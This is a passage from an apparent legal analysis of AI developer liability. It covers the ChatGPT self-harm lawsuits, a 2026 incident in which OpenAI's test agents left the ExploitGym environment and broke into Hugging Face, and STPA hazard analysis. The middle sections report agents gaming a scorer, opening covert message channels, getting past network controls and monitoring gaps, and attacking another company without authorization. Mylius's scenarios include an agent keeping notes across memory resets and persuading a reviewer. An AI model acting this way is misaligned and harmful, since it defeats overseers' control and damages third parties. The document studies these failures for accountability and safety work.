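The claim about testing relies on OpenAI's own figures. In August 2025 it published a report on its next model, GPT-5, which the family says implies that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o with one question at a time. GPT-4o had scored 100 percent in the category covering instructions for self-harm. In conversations with several questions and answers, its score was 73.5 percent. The conversations may have been harder in other ways too, so their length may not explain the whole difference. But if a user had ten conversations as difficult as those in the test, and the results were independent, the chance of a safe outcome every time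 would be

0.735¹⁰ = 0.046

or less than 1 in 20. Testing with single questions would have missed this much as T2's one-litre reactor gave its owners a misleading picture of cooling.

The family also alleges that Altman moved the launch of GPT-4o forward to 13 May 2024, one day before an announcement by Google, and overruled safety staff who wanted more time. This allegedly cut months of planned testing to a week. If a jury believed this, it could find that OpenAI knew its testing was incomplete, which is worse than not thinking of a test.

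On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that it had learned "over time" that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". The family calls this an admission. It shows that OpenAI knew by August 2025, but OpenAI did not say when it found out. If it found out only after Adam died in April, it could not have warned his parents in time, and they would have to show that it should have found out earlier. They rely on the "known or knowable" rule from *Anderson* for that.

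### The change in ChatGPT's rules

In October 2025 the family also alleged that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards in the months before Adam's death (Ostrovsky, 2025), an accusation that does not depend on anything hidden in the model. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines told ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. In May 2024 OpenAI replaced them with a document that told the model to let users in distress "feel heard and understood" and not to quit the conversation. In February 2025 it moved self-harm from the list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care.

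The family says OpenAI did this to keep people talking. In the same documents, however, OpenAI told ChatGPT to encourage people to seek support and to give them details of crisis services, and in the 2025 version it said ChatGPT must not encourage or enable self-harm. The earlier rule may also have been narrower than the family claims, since a person who describes feeling suicidal is not necessarily asking for content that promotes suicide. Abruptly refusing to talk to somebody in distress could also do harm.

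The family has a stronger argument about feasibility. ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted books, so OpenAI knew how to build a firm limit. Boeing had a similar problem with MCAS, because it had already built a safer version for a military tanker. OpenAI might reply that a request for a whole book is easier to recognize than a person in danger, but it also had software for recognizing people in danger.

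### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI replied in court on 25 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that Adam's full chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death. It said he had told the chatbot that he had been having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the family had quoted selected passages that "require more context". The company gave the transcripts to the court under seal.

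These arguments are mainly about causation. They may succeed, although the family says ChatGPT need only have been a substantial factor in the death, which leaves room for other causes. The referrals are much less useful as a defence against the claim that OpenAI knew of the danger. They show that the safeguards had some effect, but also that the system had responded to signs of danger more than 100 times and that the conversations continued.

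OpenAI also blamed misuse of ChatGPT and cited its terms of use, which require a parent's permission for users under 18 and forbid using the service for self-harm. Teenagers who sign up without asking their parents and people in distress who ignore the terms are at least as predictable as a press operator who wedges down a button. A ban in the terms would be a better defence if OpenAI had tried to enforce it.

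*OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports that the company also said GPT-4o had passed mental health testing before its release, and that it invoked Section 230. The testing would help its defence only if it covered long conversations like Adam's. Section 230, a 1996 law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post there. *Intellectual Property Litigation, Protection, and AI Legal Matters*, a law firm's commentary, describes it as unsettled whether the law protects a developer whose own machine produced the words. The law is a poor fit for a chatbot's answer because no other user wrote it.

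Seven more suits followed in California in November 2025. Axios' *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health* (2025) reports that the claimants accuse OpenAI of rushing GPT-4o to market with limited safety testing. This is mostly a claim that OpenAI could have discovered the danger. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) says that by 27 February 2026 the court had combined some of the Californian cases into one proceeding and lawyers were planning to file more.

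### Florida and eight other states

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026 for deceptive and unfair trade practices and for creating a public nuisance. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* that they had "ignored internal and external safety warnings". He is therefore alleging that they actually knew of the risks. His office also accuses OpenAI of suppressing warnings from its own staff.

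The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) takes much of its evidence about ChatGPT's dangers from published studies, news reports and other people's lawsuits. It covers violence and bad medical advice as well as self-harm. In one of the studies, researchers posing as teenagers found that ChatGPT typically gave a brief warning about risky behaviour and then gave the harmful advice anyway. That study came out in August 2025, after Adam Raine's death, so it can be evidence only of what OpenAI knew, or should have known, later, while it went on offering ChatGPT to teenagers. That later period matters to Florida's case because the state wants the court to stop practices that it says are continuing.

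Another study is better evidence of what OpenAI knew. Over four weeks, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on chatbots. Florida attributes this work to the MIT Media Lab, but *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), an April post on OpenAI's forum, links to it as a joint trial by the Media Lab and OpenAI, so the company could hardly claim not to know the result. The finding gave OpenAI a reason to investigate, though it does not prove that ChatGPT makes people lonely, since lonely people may use it more.

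Florida's argument about children's ages stretches the meaning of knowledge. A federal privacy rule requires a company to get parents' consent if it has actual knowledge that children under 13 are using its service. The Florida Attorney General's Office says that OpenAI knows this because of "widespread reporting", and cites research in which 9 percent of children aged eight and nine used AI chatbots. News reports are good evidence of what a company ought to know. A court might infer that OpenAI's managers read them, but in *Garcia* Conway insisted on the difference between knowing and having reason to know. Florida also alleges that the free version of ChatGPT did not check ages, which would mean OpenAI had not tried to find out.

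The state may be able to win its deception claim without proving what OpenAI knew. When Conway listed what a private claimant must show under the same Florida law, she named a deceptive or unfair practice, causation and damage, but not knowledge. What Altman knew matters more for his personal liability, which Florida bases on "reckless and willful conduct".

On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts under consumer protection laws. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states accuse the company of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and not adequately disclosing known risks, so they too allege actual knowledge. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports their claim that OpenAI designed the chatbot to be agreeable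 so that users would trust it, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) reports that Arizona also alleges ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents, friends or the authorities what they have told the chatbot. California's suit of November 2026 concerns another hazard, the break-in at Hugging Face.

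OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update may be among the states' best evidence. The company wrote then that a sycophantic model could raise concerns about mental health and "emotional over-reliance". From that date it could not plausibly deny knowing about the general hazard, and a court would have to ask whether it had done enough. OpenAI points to the parental controls it introduced in September 2025, reminders to take breaks, and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers introduced in August 2026. It says that "no system can be perfect". Negligence law does not require perfection, but the states also want to know whether OpenAI told the public about the flaws it knew the system had.

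## The Hugging Face break-in of 2026: what OpenAI had seen beforehand

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets. In the ChatGPT lawsuits, families and states are still trying to establish what OpenAI knew. After the break-in, OpenAI itself published much of what it had known beforehand, including several warnings its staff had seen in the preceding weeks, so the argument is now mostly about how the staff should have responded to those warnings.

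### The break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each task gives the agent a weakness in a program to exploit. To prove it has succeeded, the agent has to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026, the company ran the test without the filters that stop its public models from attempting dangerous hacking, to measure the most the agents could do. OpenAI relied on the test environment to keep the agents offline and separate from each other. But the agents shared one internal service that supplied software packages.

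Agents used flaws in that service to exchange messages and reach the internet, where they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Using these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, they ran commands on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July. They also accessed five customer datasets, according to a Hugging Face statement reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Agents running an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent carried out most of the attack. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

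OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, which tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on an improvised message board and about 700 in the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flags, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

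### Warnings and decisions

The table follows OpenAI's technical report and the summary it published the same day, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed at the time | Decision | Did it reach those in charge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Agents in training could not get files they needed. One tried to break out to the internet and failed; others began leaving messages in the shared service | Apparently nobody | None | No |
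| Late May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team, which also saw message-board activity | No reported action | Apparently not |
| 27 June | Agents scanned OpenAI's research network, a day after gaining administrator rights over the shared service | A monitoring tool; responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop | Apparently not |
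| 4–5 July | The service failed under the agents' activity | Responders, who found that agents had taken it over | Took the service offline, closed the known route and rebuilt it | The takeover did, the message board did not |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed | OpenAI's staff | Restart | OpenAI has not said who approved it |
| 8–13 July | Agents got online again, set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI | None | No |
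| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI's staff | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected | Not as OpenAI's own incident |
| 19–20 July | Agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | A monitoring tool, then investigators | Stopped ExploitGym and told Hugging Face | Yes |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shut down the research models | OpenAI's staff | Shut down most by 23 July and a last copy on 29 July | Yes |

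OpenAI writes that the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" on 5 and 6 July. But its on-call responders had traced an alert to that message board eight days earlier, and another team had seen activity on it about a month before that. Nobody had connected this information, but that would be a weak excuse in a negligence case, because a careful company makes sure such reports reach the people who decide whether a test continues.

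The leaders did learn of the 5 July discovery that agents under test had taken over an OpenAI service, and that this had begun on 26 June. That was enough to show that such agents were a hazard, even without knowing about the message board. Their staff removed a password the agents had shared, blocked the flaw and reported it to the software's maker. The tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July, agents were online again by another route. BOAC had followed similar reasoning in March 1954, when it modified the Comet to deal with every cause its committee could think of and resumed flights.

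OpenAI's own report describes an earlier incident on 26 May, more than six weeks before the July break-in. Agents in a separate training run found the exposed credentials of several Hugging Face users, created files on the platform with them and set up a small program there to relay their internet traffic. OpenAI says it has no evidence of a connection with the break-in. But the incident weakens any claim that nobody had seen its agents attack another company before July, because they were already using other people's accounts at Hugging Face without permission. OpenAI has not said whether the team that noticed unauthorized internet access in late May saw this too.

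### A rare combination or a run of ordinary failures?

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that kept working on them for a long time, and messages that drew other agents in. It also admits to weaknesses in how it passed on early warnings. In the technical report, it writes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary it writes that they "should have". The summary's wording would be much more useful to a claimant, because a negligence claim depends on what the company should have done.

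Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, describe the incident as 64 days of operational failures, from the observation in May to the shutdown of the last copy on 29 July. They call these failures "AI model hazards", using "hazard" to mean the breakdown of a safeguard rather than the source of harm. They argue that words like "rogue" and "misaligned" help the company by leading investigators to ask why a model behaved as it did instead of who decided to keep the test running.

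They are right about the decisions that mattered most. People let the test continue on 27 June and restarted it on 7 July, and judging those decisions doesn't require a theory of machine behaviour. When a company finds an intruder with administrator rights, whether a person or a program, it normally tries to learn everything the intruder did and only then reconnects the system.

But Nguyen and colleagues overstate some of their case. They link the 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages to the alert of 27 June, but Wijk and colleagues counted those on a later message board, between 8 and 13 July. The on-call staff in June may have been looking at something much smaller. Nguyen and colleagues also write that there is no evidence the agents could not be controlled. Stopping the tests did work, but the agents had repeatedly defeated the network controls, in some cases through flaws the software's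 maker did not know about. And 18 of the 64 days came after the attack on Hugging Face's servers had begun, so OpenAI had about 46 days to act on the first warning.

They also find it telling that OpenAI dismissed three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. The dismissals would be important evidence if the researchers had warned managers about these agents before July, but Nguyen and colleagues do not say that they did.

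### Unsolvable tasks and cheating in training

Before the break-in, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) = 47

times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Agents also joined the message board more often when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning.

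ExploitGym's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI looked into this in its investigation. It could easily have counted the unsolved tasks earlier. The count alone would not have been alarming, because a test that models can already pass is of little use for measuring the next model. These tasks were dangerous because the agents had no accepted way to give up. OpenAI now plans to reward models for reporting that a task is broken, or for stopping safely.

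OpenAI learned more about the research model by reviewing its training records. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent got into the place where the original was stored, copied the software and received a high score, so the training reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI found that this kind of probing had become more common during one of the model's training runs. The most serious unauthorized communication between agents had also increased.

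OpenAI had these records before July but apparently did not know about the trend. Whether it should have known depends on how much checking was reasonable. OpenAI already had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It used this software on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the break-in. The agents in those tests were often frank about what they were doing. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on, while others refused to take part.

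In August, after greatly expanding its monitoring, OpenAI estimated that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is evidence that the precaution was feasible. The software OpenAI had in early July might have done worse, but even a late or partial alert would have been better than none.

OpenAI had reason to expect that its models would cheat. It calls reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by unintended means, a long-standing problem that affects every current frontier language model. OpenAI's best-known example is about ten years old: a program playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. But cheating inside a game harms nobody, and it gave little warning that agents would break into another company.

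OpenAI's September 2024 safety report on o1, one of its first reasoning models, describes a closer precedent. During a hacking test, the target program had failed to start. The model found a badly configured service on the machine running the test, used it to start a new copy of the target, and made the copy print the flag. OpenAI considered the behaviour harmless, but noted that when the goal proved impossible, the model had gathered more resources and used them in an unexpected way. The 2026 agents did the same with far greater skill. In *Hughes*, the workmen had to foresee burns but not an explosion. A court applying that case could find that this kind of harm was foreseeable without asking whether anyone could have predicted how it would happen.

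### Judging the decisions with hindsight

All of this is easier to see after the break-in. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) measured how much knowing the outcome changes people's judgment of a precaution. Participants received the same evidence about a city that could pay for a bridge operator in winter to guard against flooding. One group, told of no flood, decided whether the city should hire the operator. Another learned that a flood had damaged a riverside property and decided whether the city had been negligent.

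In the first group, 24 percent wanted the precaution, while 57 percent of the second group found the city negligent. If the first group's judgment is the right standard, knowing about the flood accounts for more than half of the negligence findings (33 of 57 percentage points). A third group also knew about the flood but received instructions meant to reduce hindsight bias. It judged the city about as harshly as the second group did.

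A warning to the jury may therefore not be enough. It is safer to set aside everything OpenAI discovered after 11 July and ask what information was available to its staff on each earlier date.

Three entries in the table count as prior warnings to OpenAI: the observations in late May, the alert of 27 June and the takeover that responders found on 5 July. The events of 8 to 13 May and the increase in misconduct during training count only if OpenAI should already have been monitoring for them. Even the makers of the software did not know about the flaws that agents used after 8 July, so OpenAI could not have guarded against those specific flaws.

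The decision of 27 June is easier to excuse than it looks, because the responders had traced the signs of hacking to a hacking test, which may have seemed to explain them. But the test was supposed to stay inside the agents' own environments, and these agents were scanning OpenAI's network. Much less is known about late May, because OpenAI has not said what the team reported or to whom.

The restart on 7 July is the hardest decision to defend. By then the leaders knew that the test environment had failed, that the agents could take over a service, and that the agents had kept their access to it for days without anyone stopping them. Waiting would have delayed tests of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The company could also have restarted with its monitoring software switched on, or cut the agents off from the shared service. Many people in a group like Kamin and Rachlinski's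 first one would probably still have wanted one of those precautions if they had heard only this evidence.

### The limits of the outside investigation

Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of what its staff knew in May and June. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give a start date of 26 June, but almost all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. Their remit did not include OpenAI's own investigation or its planned improvements.

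They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". Some relevant activity was missing from their data. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report and allowed them to quote only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

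METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. Unlike aviation investigators, who don't need the manufacturer's invitation, METR depended on OpenAI's. Its researchers acknowledge that they had a reason to be careful, because other companies might not invite investigators in if this investigation was too unpleasant.

These limits matter less for the researchers' conclusions about the agents, because OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and twice invited them back when they had questions or found gaps. But their report cannot confirm or refute OpenAI's statement that its leaders did not know about the message board.

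### California's complaint

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It accuses the company of having "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. OpenAI could have missed signs through carelessness alone, so only the claim that it ignored them implies that it saw them.

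The first legal ground is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI assured the public that it ran its tests under strict control and constant oversight. To prove deception under this law, the state must show that the public was likely to be misled, but not that the company intended to mislead it. The table is useful evidence even if the leaders knew nothing in June, because a company that promises constant oversight is describing what its whole organisation does.

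Public nuisance, the second ground, is an unreasonable interference with a right that a community shares. Traditional examples are polluted rivers and blocked roads. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Company* (2017), a California appeals court held paint manufacturers liable for public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. Bonta's allegation that OpenAI acted "knowingly" may therefore matter more to the nuisance claim than to the claim about misleading statements.

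The nuisance claim also has to fit the facts of an attack on one company's platform, which OpenAI says did not affect OpenAI's customers. Bonta argues that the danger continues and extends to any computer connected to the internet. He relies partly on OpenAI's alleged statement to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the complaint says OpenAI had made only 27 of these incidents public.

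That leaves at least 53 cases that outsiders cannot assess. "Lost control" could mean anything from a brief visit to a forbidden website to an attack like the one on Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists some of the complaint's serious cases, which involved the software package library RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites.

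The dates of the incidents matter as much as their number. An incident that OpenAI knew about before 7 July would be strong evidence that it should have foreseen the attack. One that happened before then but came to light later shows only what the company could have found. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attack on RubyGems took place in May and became known after July, which puts it in the second group. Incidents after July cannot show that the break-in was foreseeable, but they support the claim that the danger continues.

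OpenAI might answer that 80 incidents are very few among all its tests. Suppose it ran 8 million tests and lost control in one out of every 100,000. The expected number of incidents would be

8,000,000 × 0.00001 = 80

A failure that is extremely rare in any one test can still be certain to happen somewhere. A low failure rate would help OpenAI show that it had been careful, but not that the next incident was unforeseeable.

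California wants a court order to make OpenAI change its practices, the surrender of profits and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents once for each of the two defendants, the penalties would come to

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count many more violations if it treated every misleading statement separately, but the order would probably still matter more. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his inquiry by answering his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents.

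The complaint says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, which does not quite match OpenAI's technical report. According to the report, OpenAI's own monitoring tool raised the alarm on 19 July, and the two companies linked the alarm to the attack the next day by comparing stolen credentials. This account hardly helps OpenAI, because the alarm came six days after the agents had finished with Hugging Face, and OpenAI staff had already found agents in control of an internal service on 5 July.

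### Warnings as proof of knowledge

Two suits by non-profit groups address OpenAI's knowledge differently. On 29 September Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology asked a court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without permission. Its central allegation is the headline of Law360's report, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The group relies on California's anti-hacking law and cites another state law that bars a company from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm on its own. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

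The second suit, filed on 12 November, is much broader. Public Citizen and three other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now develops Elon Musk's AI models. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes the defendants' own warnings as proof that the companies know their products are dangerous. Sam Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover.

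These statements make it hard for the companies to say that nobody could have imagined serious harm. They are much less useful for deciding what a careful company should have done on a particular day, because someone can fear the end of the world without knowing that a package service has a flaw or that a test contains 198 tasks no model can solve. The groups also allege, more precisely, that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems. If the groups can prove this, the question becomes why a company gave such a system access to anything it could attack.

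An executive who expects his warnings to be used as evidence against him may stop warning the public. But a public warning doesn't replace precautions. Warning labels did not protect the asbestos companies from liability, even though insulation workers could read them. Hugging Face was in a weaker position than those workers, because it had no say in whether OpenAI tested its agents.

### "Every major AI lab"

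OpenAI says California is singling it out for a problem that "every major AI lab" has recognized, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The complaint against the five developers gives some support to the claim about other labs, because it also lists incidents involving Anthropic's models, one of which sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

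A company that offers this statement as a defence weakens its own case, though. If every laboratory had identified the problem before July, then OpenAI had too, and a break-in of this kind was foreseeable. If the laboratories identified it only afterwards, the statement is not evidence of what they knew at the time.

To rely on industry custom, OpenAI would also need to show that its competitors tested hacking agents with equally weak safeguards. Even that might not be enough, because Hand held in *The TJ Hooper* that a whole trade can be slow to adopt an available device. OpenAI had already built monitoring software and was using it elsewhere. When it later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software settings it gives its public models, attempts to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Those settings might have spoiled a test meant to measure the most a model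 can do, but reading the agents' reasoning while they worked would not have.

Choi's proposal to judge AI developers like doctors would help OpenAI more, because following common practice is normally a defence under that standard. OpenAI would still need evidence that restarting a test two days after finding such a takeover was accepted practice among its competitors.

The company also points to its actions since July, including published reports and new safeguards, in a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Those actions may persuade a judge that a broad court order is unnecessary, but they do not change what OpenAI's staff knew on 7 July.

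By early December 2026, no rulings had been reported on the claims brought by California or the non-profit groups. The first rulings may not settle what OpenAI knew, just as Conway's order in *Garcia* did not settle what Character Technologies knew. OpenAI's internal messages from late May and 27 June would be better evidence, but the company has not published them.

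## Hazard analysis tried on language models

A company can be at fault for missing a hazard only if a careful company could have found it. T2's owners could have done a HAZOP, the structured search that chemical engineers use, and then heated their mixture a few degrees further. Developers train language models instead of designing them part by part, so it is less obvious what they should search. The most developed candidate method comes from aerospace engineering.

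### How STPA works

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for systems that depend on software. Analysts using older methods mostly look for parts that break or processes that depart from their design, while those using STPA also look for accidents in which every part does what its designers intended. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from the coast of Washington state. A car rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the devices disabled them even though no part of any car had failed, and the ferries could not unload until enough tow trucks arrived.

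The analysis has four steps. Suppose an online shop wants to use it on a customer-service agent that reads orders, talks to customers and issues refunds.

First, the analysts list the losses that the people concerned want to avoid. Here, the shop could lose money, and customers could lose money the shop owes them. Then the analysts list the hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions, which is narrower than the usual meaning of a source of harm. Two hazards here are paying refunds the shop does not owe and failing to pay those it does. The analysts invert each hazard to get a rule that the system must obey. They can add rules for when the first ones fail, such as requiring staff to notice a wrong refund in time to prevent the next.

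In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. The shop's managers set the refund policy, a supervisor can suspend the agent, and the agent can order the payment system to send money. The payment system confirms each payment, the warehouse records returned goods, and the supervisor gets a daily report. Customers' messages are information and should not control anything. But a language model receives both commands and information as text, so a customer who writes that the manager has approved a refund may end up controlling the agent. The analysts can see this weakness in the diagram before anyone has exploited it.

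Third, they take each command and ask how it could be unsafe. There are four ways:

| How the command is unsafe | Agent's command: pay a refund | Supervisor's command: suspend the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The customer returned the goods in time, but the agent does not pay | The agent is paying refunds the shop does not owe, but the supervisor does not suspend it |
| Given in the wrong circumstances | The agent pays although the customer kept the goods | The supervisor suspends the agent when nobody else can pay refunds |
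| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent pays before the warehouse has checked the parcel | The supervisor suspends the agent after the money has gone |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Does not apply, because a payment is a single act | The supervisor restarts the agent before anyone has found the cause |

The last entry resembles OpenAI's decision to resume its hacking tests on 7 July 2026.

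Leveson and Thomas describe the four types as "provably complete". That is true of the types, but analysts still have to think of the circumstances that make a command unsafe, and they can overlook some.

The fourth step is to look for scenarios that explain each unsafe command. The agent might take a printed return label in the delivery company's record as proof that the parcel has arrived, and refund a customer who kept the goods. The supervisor might not suspend the agent because the daily report gives the number of refunds but not the number of items returned. The analysts also ask how a correct command could go wrong. If the payment system sends the money but its confirmation gets lost, the agent may pay again. If the shop limits each refund to £50, the agent could still lose £10,000 in a day by wrongly paying 200 refunds at the limit. Boeing's limit on MCAS had the same gap because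 it applied to each activation separately.

The shop can then turn the scenarios into requirements. Ordinary software outside the model can check the warehouse record before releasing money, block a second payment for the same return, and stop all refunds once they reach a daily limit. Nobody has to predict how a customer might talk the model into a refund, because STPA requires only a list of the commands the model can give. Developers can write that list even though they cannot list everything a model might do.

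That advantage shrinks as the list of commands grows, from a handful for a refund agent to an enormous number for an agent with full use of a computer. STPA is also less informative about a chatbot that only outputs text, because the harm lies in the content of the text. It could still have been useful in the Raine case by prompting analysts to ask what happens if the system does not end a conversation, or alert anyone, when a user shows repeated signs of self-harm.

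Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons STPA found everything that older methods such as HAZOP found, and more, with less effort. Both teach and promote the method, so comparisons by people with no stake in it would be more convincing.

### The 2025 trial

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, tried the method on a hypothetical AI company that uses an agent for its own research. The agent can read confidential code and browse the internet, so the danger is that it will send the code to outsiders. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case for this situation, so Mylius could compare his results with theirs.

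He chose one hazard from a list of 18 and worked out four unsafe commands, with a scenario for each. In one scenario, staff detect that the agent is trying to send code out but delay shutting it down because they want to finish important research, they believe closer monitoring will be enough, and the security team lacks the authority to overrule the research managers. In another, the agent leaves notes for itself in files it is allowed to edit, so that information survives when the company resets its memory. The designers had assumed it would use those files only for its work. In a third, the agent persuades a human reviewer to approve suspicious work.

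Mylius published the paper in September 2025, eight months before OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for each other in a shared software service. His list of hazards also included an agent that "creates unauthorized communication channels". OpenAI's on-call staff advised on 27 June 2026 that the test did not have to stop, although nothing published so far shows that commercial pressure influenced them. A claimant could use the paper as evidence that a careful developer would have considered both problems. OpenAI could answer that anyone can search a long list and pick out the two predictions that came true, as with the questions Boeing's engineers asked about MCAS. It could add that the entry about communication channels came from the list Mylius started with, not from the STPA itself, though any developer who wrote such a list could have included that entry.

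The trial is weaker evidence that STPA finds what other methods miss. Mylius says unstructured reviews "may" miss the causes he found. He compared his results only with the earlier sketch, which was not meant to be exhaustive, and he does not claim that other systematic methods would have done worse. He also had no real system to analyse, and he left out everything before the agent begins operating, including its training. A fair test would give the same real system to two teams, one using STPA and one holding ordinary expert discussions, and compare what they find. Mylius recommends that developers start with a pilot by one or two people.

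The burden of using STPA, B in Hand's formula, seems small. According to a Google report that Mylius cites, two engineers working part-time for five months used STPA to analyze the reliability of a Google service. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. If "part-time" meant half-time, the study took five months of one engineer's work. But STPA doesn't estimate P, the probability of harm, so it can help a company decide where to look but not how much to spend on what it finds.

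Mylius suggests that language models could do part of the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) reports an STPA of such a tool. The hazards it found included a report being emailed with unresolved errors and a doctored system description steering the analysis. A developer that delegated the search for hazards to a model would therefore have to check the model as well.

### What developers' frameworks and safety cases cover

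By September 2025 all the frontier AI companies had published safety frameworks, which commit them to specific protective measures once a model reaches a given level of dangerous capability. Mylius looked at how Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI identify hazards. Their frameworks mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method.

A workshop has some value, and a HAZOP is itself a meeting of experts. But a HAZOP adds a fixed list of questions and a written record, which would help a company that bears the burden of proof, as in *Feldman* or under Britain's section 40.

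Some developers also plan to write safety cases, the documents that Lord Cullen wanted from oil platform operators after Piper Alpha. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), from a centre for AI safety at the University of York, compare the safety cases proposed for frontier AI with those in older industries. They think AI researchers use the term but have adopted little of the method.

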